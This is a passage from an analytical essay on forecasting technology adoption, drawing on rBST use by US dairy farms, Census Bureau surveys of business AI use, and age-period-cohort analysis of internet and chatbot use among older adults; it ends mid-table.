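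Dropouts also provide evidence about people who have never tried the product. In the 2005 survey, 53% of triers with fewer than 50 cows had stopped using it, as had 42% of those with 50 to 99 cows, but only 16% of those with 100 to 499. The small farms that tried rBST were probably the keenest, or those with the best reason to expect a benefit. Since about half of them stopped, the small farms that never tried it would probably have done no better with it.

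The same calculation is possible for AI tools. The best evidence of what would happen if the remaining 85% of a profession tried a chatbot may be how many of the first 15% kept using it. But this works only if the product stays the same, as rBST did from 1994 to 2005. Someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 abandoned a much weaker product than the one on offer now, so for AI tools, when people quit matters as much as whether they quit.

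### More milk, but not more money

Farmers who stopped gave the California researchers more than 50 different reasons. Many said the hormone hadn't worked or wasn't worth the cost, and many blamed it for udder infections, lameness or loss of condition in their cows. In a Wisconsin study that An cites, 82% of farmers who stopped said it was not cost-effective.

There is little doubt that rBST increases milk production. One study of 340 herds in the north-eastern United States found at least six pounds more milk per cow per day in herds that used it. But studies of working farms in New York and Connecticut, and a later one with national data, found no significant difference in profit due to rBST. The extra milk required more spending on feed, labour and the hormone itself.

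Ott and Rendleman, by contrast, used a 1996 government survey of 1,178 dairy producers to estimate that treating 73% of a herd with rBST, the most profitable share, would raise net returns by $126 per cow. The typical user treated only half the herd. Users also differ from non-users in ways that affect profit, the same problem Suri faced with hybrid maize in Kenya. In the 2005 survey, users had much better margins than non-users, but they also had larger herds and better equipment, so the comparison can't show that the hormone caused the difference.

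An average gain of about zero could also mean that some farms gained and others lost. If so, we would expect roughly what happened, which is that the farmers who gained kept using the hormone, those who lost stopped, and use levelled off well below the forecasts. No farm could legally buy the product in 1993, so a forecaster then could not have measured profit on working farms. But the first field studies were out by the late 1990s, when use was still growing, and they gave a better warning of the plateau than the adoption curve did. Experiment-station trials had shown a profit, so it also mattered where profit was measured.

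Price may have contributed to the abandonment. Three other companies had been developing their own versions of rBST, but the cost of winning approval deterred them, leaving Monsanto as the only supplier. Barham and Foltz think more farmers might have kept using rBST if competition had lowered the price. On this view, some of the farmers who stopped using it rejected it only at Monsanto's price.

### Herd size and the equipment that goes with it

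Herd size was the strongest predictor of use in every region that Barham and colleagues studied. Farm and Dairy's *BST use leveling off in Wisconsin* reports that in 1999, 5% of Wisconsin farms with fewer than 50 cows used rBST, compared with 75% of those with more than 200. But there was no fixed herd size at which the hormone became profitable. A farm with 250 cows had about a 50% chance of using rBST in Wisconsin, where the average herd was about 60 cows, but only a 25% chance in Utah, where herds of 250 were ordinary.

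This makes it unlikely that size was the direct cause. Barham and Foltz suggest that specialisation matters instead, since a worker who only looks after the cows can manage the injections and feeding more closely. Western farms grow less of their own feed, so a family there can run a much larger herd before it needs specialists.

Equipment is another part of the explanation. A cow on rBST draws on her own reserves to make milk, and her condition quickly worsens unless she always has plenty of well-balanced feed. The California researchers found that farms without feed buffers were more likely to stop using the hormone. In the national data, farms with computerised feeding or individual cow records, and those that milked three times a day, were less likely to drop it. Once An controlled for such practices, herd size was no longer significantly linked to whether a farm used rBST at all. The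 causation could also run the other way, because a farmer who gets good results from rBST has more reason to invest in feeding equipment.

If missing equipment was holding farms back, use of rBST should have risen as farms modernised. In Wisconsin the share of farms using it edged up from 15% in 1999 to 16% in 2001, but the estimated number of users fell. The share rose only because non-users were leaving dairying faster, which made it a misleading measure of demand. The same could happen in a shrinking profession where people who avoid AI retire first, so a forecaster needs the number of users as well as the percentage.

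### When the buyers objected

The farmers' early worry about consumers proved justified more than a decade later. The Food and Drug Administration saw no difference between milk from treated and untreated cows, but some shoppers did, and dairies began to label milk from untreated cows. *Technology Adoption and Product Differentiation* (An, 2009) describes how large retailers, including Safeway, Wal-Mart and Kroger, responded by stocking only that kind. By January 2008, Purdue University reported, the cooperatives that bought milk in the region around Indiana were asking farmers to pledge not to use rBST. No commercial test could detect the hormone, so farmers signed affidavits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Hormone-free' milk spurs labeling debate* (2008).

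Buyers' objections to rBST affect the decisions of farmers who have no objection themselves. If untreated milk earns a premium, farmers who use rBST sell more milk but get a lower price per gallon. A cooperative that refuses treated milk takes the decision away from its farmers.

National surveys by the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) show how rBST use changed. These figures, from USDA's *Trends in Dairy Cattle Health and Management Practices in the United States* (2022), are the percentages of farms using rBST at the time of the interview.

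| Herd size | 1996 | 2002 | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 cows | 6.5% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| 100 to 499 cows | 21.0% | 32.2% | 28.8% | 14.0% |
| 500 or more cows | 38.7% | 54.4% | 42.7% | 28.6% |
| All farms | 9.4% | 15.2% | 15.2% | 9.7% |

The overall rate of rBST use was the same in 2002 and 2007, but the rate among the largest herds fell by almost 12 percentage points. The overall rate stayed level because small farms were closing and large ones, which used rBST more, made up a growing share of the total. By 2014 use had fallen in every size class.

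The retailers' campaign can't explain all of this. Use had levelled off by about 2001, and thousands of farmers had given up the hormone before the big chains acted, so weak profit better explains the plateau. The cooperatives' pledges fit the later decline better. However, Dairy Herd Management's *Monsanto to sell Posilac division* reports that Monsanto said its 2008 sales were running ahead of 2007 despite the bans, most of which applied to drinking milk. The two causes probably reinforced each other, since a farmer who was barely breaking even on rBST lost little by signing a pledge.

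Monsanto offered the business for sale that August, and Elanco, the animal-health division of the drug company Eli Lilly, bought it for $300 million. Elanco later looked for a buyer too. A Brazilian company took over the factory in Georgia in 2018 and restarted production the next year, partly to supply the Brazilian market, according to the Associated Press (2019). Dairy Herd Management's *BST Use Varies Across the Country* gives a later government estimate that under 9% of American herds used the hormone. The rate was 5% in California and under 7% among herds of 1,000 or more cows, whose owners had once been the most eager to use it. Kansas had the highest rate, about a third, probably because buyers there still accepted milk from treated cows.

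A non-user in one of these later surveys might be a farmer who found rBST unprofitable, one who never wanted it, or one who would use it again if the cooperative allowed it. Only the last is barred in the sense used here, and to predict what that farmer will do, a forecaster has to predict what the milk buyer will do. By contrast, American farmers who adopted genetically engineered insect-resistant or herbicide-tolerant crops mostly kept growing them, so general resistance to genetic engineering would have been a poor guide to any one product.

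Lesser, Bernard and Billah (1999) reviewed the rBST forecasts in *Methodologies for ex ante projections of adoption rates for agbiotech products* and concluded that surveys of potential users can give reasonable projections, but that opposition has the most effect when products carry labels. For AI tools, that means finding out who buys the work and whether they want to know how it was made. A translator or illustrator who is happy to use AI may still give it up because a client asks for a signed statement that none was used. A survey of translators' attitudes would miss this, but a survey of their clients might detect it years before it appeared in the number of users.

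## American firms and AI: what they expected and what they did

The US Census Bureau has asked American businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023, whereas the California researchers asked dairy farmers about their plans once a year. The Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. A forecaster can therefore compare each round of expectations with the use that firms reported six months later.

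Every year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million employers and divides it into six panels of about 200,000. It contacts a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets a request every 12 weeks, for a total of four or five before the next sample replaces it. Replying is voluntary. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports a response rate of about 16% in the winter of 2023–24, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports about 10% two years later.

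The headline figure for AI use counts each business once, whatever its size, so it mostly describes small firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows that about 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees and only 0.9% have 250 or more, though those larger firms employ 56% of workers. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers.

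### From 3.7% to 25%

| Date | Firms using AI | What the question covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | Producing goods or services |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | Producing goods or services |
| September 2024 | about 5.7% | Producing goods or services |
| September 2025 | about 10% | Producing goods or services |
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% | Any business function |
| 5 April 2026 | 19.8% | Any business function |
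| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% | Any business function |
| 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | Any business function, with AI renamed |

The figure for September 2024 is calculated from Allen's growth rate for the following twelve months. The figures from November 2025 onwards come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Bureau's results.

Most of the jump in November 2025 came from a change in the survey question. Until then the Census Bureau had asked about AI in "producing goods or services". In test interviews, some respondents thought this did not apply to them because they did not see their business as producing either. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring or accounting. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes these findings from the Bureau's notes. The Bureau widened the question to "any of its business functions",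 and about one in twelve of the firms that would have counted as non-users in September counted as users in November. A government shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks in between, so a little of the rise may be real growth.

The size of the jump varied by industry. By Allen's figures, reported use rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. Some of the 95% of manufacturers outside the old count already used AI in the office, so a forecaster who treated them all as waiting or refusing would have misclassified those firms.

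On 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again, this time to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, compared with 24.6% before, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Asking whether a business uses AI misses some use by employees at firms that have not adopted it. In the winter of 2025–26, 17.9% of businesses said the business used AI, while 22.6% said their employees used it for work, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

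### How good were the expectations?

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026), Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compared firms' expected and actual AI use from 2023 to 2026. They found that AI use at first grew more slowly than firms had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the expected rate. On average, the expected share was within two percentage points of the actual one, according to BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, but accuracy varied greatly between industries.

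Two percentage points is a generous margin for a share that started below 4%. The natural baseline for judging the firms' plans is a forecast of no change.

| When the Bureau asked | Use at the time | Expected in six months | Actual use about six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 17.9% | 21.6% | 21.1% |

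In February 2024 the firms' expectations were 0.9 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been 0.3 points too low. In the latest comparison their expectations were off by half a point, while a forecast of no change would have been off by more than three. This is evidence that firms as a group can now forecast six months ahead.

Firms' expectations also rose before growth in their use of AI sped up. Nathan Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, shifted the expectations forward by six months and compared them with actual use. The share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, and growth in actual use sped up at the beginning of 2025.

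Highfill and Samuels think firms may be learning to judge what AI can do for them, but say a longer data series is needed to confirm it. Firms' expectations also matched their actual use nationally but not in every industry. TechInformed reports that at the end of 2025, firms in finance and professional services, already among the heaviest users, underestimated how much their use would grow by the second quarter of 2026.

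Like Pew's question about the next 12 months, the Bureau's question can't separate firms that plan to adopt later from firms that never will. In the winter of 2025–26, about 22% of firms in the survey were undecided. If a third of them had started using AI by the summer and everyone else had done as they expected, use would have reached about 29%, but it reached 21%. So most of the undecided firms either didn't start or only offset firms that dropped their plans or stopped using AI.

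### A correct total from wrong answers

A two-point rise in the share of firms using AI may mean that 2% of firms started using it and none stopped, or that 6% started and 4% stopped, as many dairy farmers did with the milk hormone.

The figures from the survey's first winter show how wide the range of possible flows is. Of every 1,000 firms, about 50 were using AI and 28 non-users expected to start within six months. Of the 50 users, 34 expected to continue, 7 expected to stop and 9 didn't know. By September 2024 about 57 in 1,000 were using it. Three of the many histories that fit are:

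- No user stopped, and 7 firms started, a quarter of those that had planned to.
- The 7 users who expected to stop did so, and 14 firms started.
- Twenty users stopped, and 27 firms started.

Bonney and colleagues drew attention to the roughly one in seven firms using AI that expected to stop, a high rate for a new technology. Those firms were small, averaging 22 employees against 34 for all firms using AI. Nobody has published how many of them actually stopped.

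The Bureau could check whether individual firms did what they expected, because it kept the same sample from July 2025 to July 2026. For each firm that replied in both the winter and the early summer, it has the firm's winter expectation and its actual use in the early summer. About 117,000 businesses replied in the winter. If a fifth of them replied again, the Bureau could follow some 23,000 firms, including about 4,000 that had been using AI, and could measure the share of those users that stopped to within about one percentage point. No published study appears to have done this.

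Such a study would probably overstate how often firms start and stop using AI. The question covers only the last two weeks, so a firm that uses AI once a month for its accounts might answer yes in March and no in June. A different employee might also fill in the form the second time. Researchers could remove much of this error by asking firms that seem to have stopped whether they really have.

Private spending data come closer to measuring exits. Ramp, which provides corporate cards to American businesses, can see which of its customers pay AI companies. The share paying OpenAI rose by two percentage points in December 2025, to 36.8%. In February, Ramp (2026) reported that about 4% of businesses paying OpenAI cancel their subscription or contract each month, and that the rate for Anthropic was nearly identical. If the rate was also 4% in December, about 1.4% of Ramp's customers left OpenAI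 that month, and about 3.4% must have joined for the share to rise by two points.

At a steady 4% a month, 39% of customers would cancel within a year, though some of them may keep using AI. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, so a business that cancelled one contract often still had the other. A business that cancels a subscription may also move to a free tool. Ramp's rate is therefore roughly an upper limit on how fast paying customers abandon AI altogether, and the true rate could be much lower. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American firms, which is one reason its estimate of AI use in December 2025 was 46.6% when the Census Bureau's was about 18%.

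### Firms for which AI is "not applicable"

In the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau asked firms that did not expect to use AI why not. Of these firms, 80.9% answered "Not applicable to this business" and 7.3% said they did not know what AI could do. Fewer cited cost, a shortage of skilled staff or regulation. "Not applicable" was also the most common reason in a Census survey covering 2016 to 2018, before ChatGPT, and in the survey of winter 2025–26, where lack of knowledge again came second.

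At face value, the firms that answered "not applicable" do not use AI because it does not suit their work, like corn farmers before anyone had bred seed for their soil. Bonney and colleagues suggest that barber shops, nail salons and dry cleaners may not yet see a use for AI, and that some firms that gave this answer may not know what it can do. The 2025 test interviews suggest there was also a third group, which used AI but did not think the question was about them.

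The ways firms use AI cast doubt on the face-value reading. Among firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26, 52% used it for sales and marketing. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85% said employees used it for writing or editing. Almost every business, including a dry cleaner, has to find customers and write to them. But a tool that works can still not be worth the trouble. A barber with a full appointment book gains little from better advertisements, much as a southern family with idle land gained little from a bigger corn crop.

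Researchers could sort these firms with a trial like the ones used for corn yields. They could take 200 dry cleaners that say AI is not applicable, give a random half a subscription and a few hours of help, and compare their sales and working hours with the other half's after a year. A clear gain would mean most of them had been unaware that AI could help, while no gain would mean they had judged their business correctly.

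The totals can't show whether firms that answered "not applicable" have since adopted AI. About 71% of firms did not expect to use AI in early 2024, and 80.9% of those gave this answer, which is about 57% of all firms. Use in November 2026 was 25%, so the other 43% of firms could account for all the users. Only if use passed 43% would the totals show that some "not applicable" firms had adopted AI, and even then the result would be uncertain because some users could be new firms that never answered the question.

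The order of industries has not changed much either. In the Census figures for early 2024, construction was near the bottom and the information industry, which includes software and publishing, was at the top. They rank similarly in Ramp's 2026 data, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). This pattern could appear if AI suits construction badly, but also if construction firms are several years behind.

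### The fall that worried people in 2025

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census figures by firm size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, AI use had fallen from 13.5% in June to 12% in August, the first such fall since the survey began asking about AI. Notebookcheck reported that the figures were adding to talk of an "AI winter". The Tech.co article *US Census Bureau* suggested that companies were probably cutting back because AI had benefited them less than promised.

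The chart averaged six surveys at a time, but each included few large firms. Around 20,000 businesses answered each survey in late 2025 and only about 2.2% of them had 250 or more employees, by Allen's figures, or roughly 440 large firms a survey. With samples of that size, the difference between two six-survey averages has a margin of error of nearly two points either way, so a fall of 1.5 points is within the margin.

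The survey also began using a new sample of firms on 14 July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). The June average came from the old sample and the late-August average mostly from the new one, so the drop did not show that any particular company had stopped using AI.

Readers of the chart could also have looked at the national total, which kept rising and reached about 10% in September. Large firms are too few to affect it much. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted straight lines to the national figures up to 5 October 2025 and found growth of 1.2 points a year until August 2024 and 4.4 points a year after that. Poleg chose the turning point by searching for the best fit, so the exact date means little, but the lines show no sign of adoption ending.

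There may still have been a real pause. Allen found that growth slowed in the second quarter of 2025 in most of the big industries, but not finance. Ramp's index, which doesn't depend on surveys, slipped from 42.5% in May to 42% in June, its first fall since the start of 2023. In The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian says the index fell because more companies were cancelling chatbot subscriptions, while spending on direct access to AI models kept growing. By September 2026 more than half of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying for AI.

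The Census Bureau's old measure can't show whether large firms recovered, because the shutdown and the new question ended that series within weeks. On the new measure, the large firms that were supposedly giving up on AI led the next stage of growth. Use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, according to Willison's updated version of the chart. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found significant growth between December 2025 and May 2026 only among firms with 20 or more employees.

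Some large firms may nonetheless have tried AI in 2025 and given it up for good, since new users could have outnumbered them. But the later figures rule out the general retreat by big companies that many people forecast from the chart.

### Slow organisations or low returns

Two explanations for low AI use among firms lead to opposite forecasts. If organisations are slow to change, most non-users are deferring and will adopt AI later. If AI brings many firms little benefit, a large share of non-users will keep rejecting it, and some current users will stop using it.

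Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the first view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of its effects. The usual precedent is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with a single electric motor gained the owner little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let the owner rearrange the whole factory. According to San Francisco Fed (2026), inventors had alternating-current motors by the 1880s, but individual motors transformed factories only in the 1920s. Goldschlag notes that electricity's share of the horsepower in American manufacturing rose from 9% in 1909 to 53% in 1929.

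In the winter of 2023–24, half of the firms using AI had changed nothing in order to use it, like the factory with one big motor. Only 21% had trained staff, and 20% had developed new ways of working. Among firms that expected to use AI soon, 42% planned to train staff and 38% planned to develop new ways of working. The firms that could not buy GitHub's coding assistant until their next contract review were also delayed for reasons that had little to do with the product.

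Some evidence also suggests that returns can come late. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers with data for 2017 and 2021 and found that firms using industrial AI at first lost productivity. Early adopters that got through these losses later grew faster on average. A firm that gave up during the losses would look like one for which AI did not work. However, the study covered AI for production lines, mostly before ChatGPT, and the firms that got through the losses may have been better run to begin with.

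The case for low returns rests on what firms report now. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, even though 69% of the firms used it. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Even if that forecast is right, a gain that size may not justify the time a small firm would spend learning the tools, so the firm could sensibly reject AI.

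Highfill and Samuels found something similar when they compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI from 2016 to 2018 with each industry's later output and productivity. Productivity grew faster in industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. For the other motives, including automating work, the links were mostly unclear.

Most of this evidence fits both accounts, since a firm that has yet to reorganise and a firm that will never benefit both report no effect today. Other observations would separate them:

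| What to measure | If organisations are slow | If returns are low |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that stopped using AI | Many come back | Few come back |
| Firms that kept using it | Use spreads to more departments | Use stays in one or two |
| Gains by years of use | Losses or nothing at first, then gains, mainly in firms that retrained staff | Near zero, even in those firms |
| New firms against old ones in the same trade | New firms adopt sooner and gain more | Little difference |

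The baseline for the second row is that 57% of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau listed. If that share is much the same in two or three years among firms that were already using AI that winter, the case for low returns will be stronger. The comparison has to leave out newer users because they usually start with one or two functions, which would raise the share.

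Spending records could give earlier warning. In *Are we in an AI bubble?*, Kharazian names smaller long-term contracts and falling customer retention as the two changes that would alter his view that business spending on AI will keep growing. A firm that commits to AI for several years has probably reorganised some work around it, whereas a firm on a monthly subscription can easily cancel.

So far, evidence on the last row supports slow organisations as the explanation. In early 2024, 7.1% of the youngest firms used AI, compared with 2.8% of the oldest. Yotzov and colleagues also found more use among younger firms, and in McElheran and colleagues' study young manufacturers suffered less from the early losses than old ones. But new firms are often software companies or consultancies, where AI is most useful, and their founders may like new tools. Comparing old and new firms within one narrow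 trade, such as accountancy, would remove much of the difference in their work. The Bureau can already match most firms in its survey to their ages.

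## Older adults and AI chatbots: age, year or generation

Younger firms use AI more than older ones, and younger people use it more than older people. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that in February 66% of Americans under 30 used chatbots, as did 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64, and 23% of those 65 and over. There are three common explanations for such a gap, and they lead to different forecasts for 2040:

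- Old age itself lowers use. Memory and eyesight get worse, and retired people have no office work to hand to a chatbot. Today's 30-year-olds will use chatbots less when they are 70, and the gap will last.
- The generation now over 65 is reluctant. These people learned to work and shop without such tools and won't change. The gap will close over several decades, as they die and others take their place.
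- Everyone is taking up chatbots, and older people started later. The gap will close in years.

If older people are adopting later, most of the 77% who don't use a chatbot are postponing adoption. If either of the other explanations is right, many of them will never adopt.

### Why a table of use by age cannot settle it

Demographers distinguish age effects, which come with getting older, period effects, which reach everyone in the same calendar years, and cohort effects, which depend on when someone was born. The simplest model adds them together. Leaving out a constant,

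use = αA + πP + γC

where A is a person's age, P is the year of the survey and C is the year of birth. The difficulty is that A = P − C. Nobody can find two people who differ in age but share both a birth year and a survey year. Replacing C with P − A gives

use = (α − γ)A + (π + γ)P

A table of use by age and year determines only two combinations of the per-year effects of age (α), survey year (π) and birth year (γ). These are α − γ, the difference between people a year apart in age in the same survey, and π + γ, the yearly change at a given age. Adding any number to both α and γ and subtracting it from π leaves every prediction the same, so the table can't determine the three effects separately.

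Suppose surveys ten years apart find these invented shares of users:

| Age | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 50 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 70 | 10% | 30% | 50% |

In any one survey, use falls by 1 point for each extra year of age, so α − γ is −1. At any given age, use rises by 2 points a year, so π + γ is 2. Two opposite accounts fit all nine figures exactly:

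| Account | Each year of age (α) | Each calendar year (π) | Each later year of birth (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old age lowers use | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Older generations are reluctant | 0 | +1 | +1 |

A forecaster who extends the straight lines doesn't need to choose between the two accounts, because both predict that 70% of 70-year-olds will be users in year 30. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, point out that straight-line forecasts in general don't depend on this choice.

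The choice of explanation matters once one of the effects stops, as the period effect must when a technology matures. Suppose the period effect stops in year 20, when 50% of 70-year-olds use the technology. If old age lowers use, that share will stay at 50%. If older generations are reluctant, it will rise to 60% in year 30 and 70% in year 40, as people from keener generations reach 70.

The problem affects only the straight-line part of each effect. Researchers can estimate bends, such as a sudden drop in use after 80 or one unusually reluctant generation, without any extra assumption.

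### What each way out assumes

The most common way to separate the effects of age, year and generation is to assume that one of them is zero. In the invented table, assuming that age has no effect leaves only the explanation that older generations are reluctant. Assumptions that look milder can be just as strong. If a researcher assumes that 30-year-olds and 31-year-olds are equally inclined to use chatbots, other things being equal, that also sets α to zero in the table, which fixes the effect of age at every age up to 70.

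Some statistical models make an assumption about cohorts that is easy to miss. A hierarchical age-period-cohort model treats each birth cohort's departure from the average as random. Fosse and Winship found that this model usually estimates a straight-line cohort effect close to zero, partly because there are more cohort categories than survey years. A researcher could easily mistake that result for evidence that generations don't matter.

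A more cautious approach is to assume only the direction of an effect and calculate the range of values that remain possible. *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) gives formulas for this. Suppose that ageing never makes people keener on chatbots (α ≤ 0), and that later generations are never less keen than earlier ones (γ ≥ 0). In the invented table, α must then lie between −1 and 0, γ between 0 and 1, and π between 1 and 2. Under any account that fits these assumptions, the calendar year explains at least half of the rise at any given age.

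Even these assumptions can fail. Lablih and Sciarini analysed internet voting in 46 Swiss ballots between 2004 and 2019 and found that voters born between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s were more likely to vote online than either younger or older voters.

A panel cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of the calendar year, because its members get a year older each year. It measures only the sum of the two, α + π, which is +1 under both accounts in the invented table.

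Researchers can also measure the factors through which age or generation is thought to affect chatbot use, such as memory, retirement and schooling. If differences in memory and retirement accounted for the whole gap in use between 50-year-olds and 80-year-olds, age would be a better explanation than generation. This method works only if researchers have identified the right causes and measured them well.

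### Following Americans online since 2000

Internet use is a useful test of these ideas because the outcome is known. Pew Research Center's *Young Adults Are Most Likely to Use The Internet* gives yearly figures from 2000 to 2015, shown here beside those for chatbots.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, 2000 | 70% | 61% | 46% | 14% |
| Internet, 2008 | 89% | 84% | 72% | 38% |
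| Internet, 2015 | 96% | 93% | 81% | 58% |
| Chatbots, February 2026 | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |

Among people under 65, chatbot use in 2026 is within four percentage points of internet use in 2000. People 65 and over are more likely to use chatbots than people that age were to use the internet in 2000.

Imagine a forecaster in 2000 who wants to predict internet use among people 65 and over in 2015. If only age mattered, the answer would be 14% again. If only generation mattered, each birth cohort would keep the share of users it had in 2000. Everyone over 65 in 2015 had been at least 50 in 2000. About three-quarters of them were aged 65 to 79, and came from the group that had been 46% online. The other quarter were 80 or older, and came from the group that had been 14% online. The forecast would be

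0.75 × 46% + 0.25 × 14% = 38%

The actual figure was 58%. About 24 points of the 44-point rise came from cohort replacement, as people who were already online grew old and took the place of people who were not. The other 20 points came from people who went online after 2000, when they were at least 50. On these figures, about a third of the people who had been offline in 2000 had since gone online.

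Among people who were 50 to 64 in 2000, the share online must have risen by at least 12 points by 2015, from 46%. If they and the older group were equally likely to be online in 2015, their share would have been 58%. If no one from the older group had gone online since 2000, it would have been 73%.

The split between replacement and adoption is rough. People who were online in 2000 tended to be richer and better educated, so they probably lived longer, and some of the 20 points may reflect who survived. *Age-Cohort Differences in Longitudinal Associations Between the Rate of Internet Use* (Raichur, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) suggests a gain of similar size. In its panel of Americans who were 51 or older in 2002, internet use rose from 30% to 53% by 2016, although deaths affect this gain in the same way.

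### A gap that did not narrow for eight years

The gap between people aged 30 to 49 and people 65 and over was 47 percentage points in 2000 and 46 in 2008, then fell to 35 in 2015 and about 10 in 2026. A forecaster who watched only this gap until 2008 would have been misled into thinking the older group wasn't catching up.

The odds of use (users divided by non-users) were a better guide. In 2000 the odds were 61/39, or 1.56, for people aged 30 to 49 and 14/86, or 0.16, for people 65 and over, a ratio of 9.6. The ratio was 8.6 in 2008 and 9.6 again in 2015.

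If two groups follow the same logistic curve, with a ceiling of 100% and speed b, but one starts d years later, the ratio of their odds stays constant, with the later group's odds lower by a factor of e^(bd) at every date. The older group was roughly fifteen years behind, since its 58% in 2015 was close to the younger group's 61% in 2000. The gap in percentage points began to close only when few non-users remained in the younger group.

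The ratio was about 12 in 2026, but that figure is unreliable. Only 1% of people aged 30 to 49 were offline, and rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere from 8 to 25. Pew's switch away from telephone-only polling in 2023 adds to the uncertainty.

Either age or generation could have delayed older people, so the steady ratio doesn't show why they were behind, but it does show that a gap can close without its cause going away. Any gap must close if nearly everyone ends up using a technology, but a gap with the same cause can last for decades if use levels off halfway. The final level of use therefore matters at least as much to a forecast as the reason for the gap.

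### Does ageing itself push people offline?

The rise among older Americans doesn't rule out an age effect, since a strong period effect could outweigh it. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) combined three national surveys conducted between 2010 and 2022 to look for an age effect in internet non-use among people aged 45 and over. Non-use rose with age and fell over the years, while differences between generations were less consistent.

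They used a hierarchical model, which tends to make generations look unimportant. To address this, they added a bounding analysis to two of the surveys. It assumed that non-use rises with age and falls both over time and with later birth, so their conclusion that ageing itself is a barrier is partly built into the method. In the invented table, the same three assumptions would allow age to explain anything from none of the gap to all of it.

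Zhang and Ma found that people born in the early to middle 1950s were more likely to be offline than people born just before or after. They suggest that famine and the Cultural Revolution, which disrupted this generation's schooling, had a lasting effect. This points to a difference between generations, but only for this group.

Better evidence for an age effect comes from England. *Digital inclusion in later life* (Matthews, Nazroo and Marshall, 2018) followed people aged 50 and over from 2002 to 2012. Frequent internet use rose fastest in the younger cohorts. Among the oldest, it rose at first and then began to decline, and poor health was an important factor. Following the same people over time measures the age and period effects together (α + π). The period effect was almost certainly positive in those years, so a fall in use implies a negative age effect among the very old.

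People also stop using the internet for reasons other than age. König and Seifert's *From Online to Offline and Vice Versa* (2020) compared the answers of 34,149 Europeans aged 50 and over in 2013 and 2015. The share who had used the internet in the past week rose from 51% to 53%. About 6% of the sample had stopped, so about 8% must have started. Both stopping and starting were linked to changes in health, income, work and living arrangements. Some of the 6% may still have been internet users who had not gone online that week.

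*Cohort Differences in Internet Use Amongst Older Adults* (Knowles, Steptoe and colleagues, 2025) examines possible reasons for the remaining age gap. In its English data, mostly from 2022, 1.7% of people aged 50 to 64, 7.5% of those aged 65 to 79 and 32.3% of those 80 and over never used the internet. Low scores on memory and verbal tests, less education and not having a paid job each accounted for between 5.5% and 7.8% of the age gap in regular use. Together, all eight factors in the main analysis, including wealth and physical health, accounted for 16.3% of the gap. Among people 80 and over, fewer than 5% said poor eyesight kept them from using the internet more.

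That leaves five-sixths of the gap unexplained, and a generational difference in habits could account for much of it. But the researchers split each factor in two, for example by comparing the lowest quarter of test scores with everyone else. Such crude measures probably understate the effect of ageing. The large drop after 80 suggests that a forecaster should treat people aged 65 to 79 separately from people over 80.

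### AI use over seven months

Surveys a few months apart avoid most of these difficulties, because the membership of a generation barely changes in that time. In 2025, NORC asked Americans three times how often they used AI for personal activities in everyday life. These are the shares who used it at least occasionally:

| Age | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 54% | 70% | 73% |
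| 30–44 | 61% | 70% | 65% |
| 45–59 | 50% | 59% | 66% |
| 60 and over | 36% | 44% | 50% |

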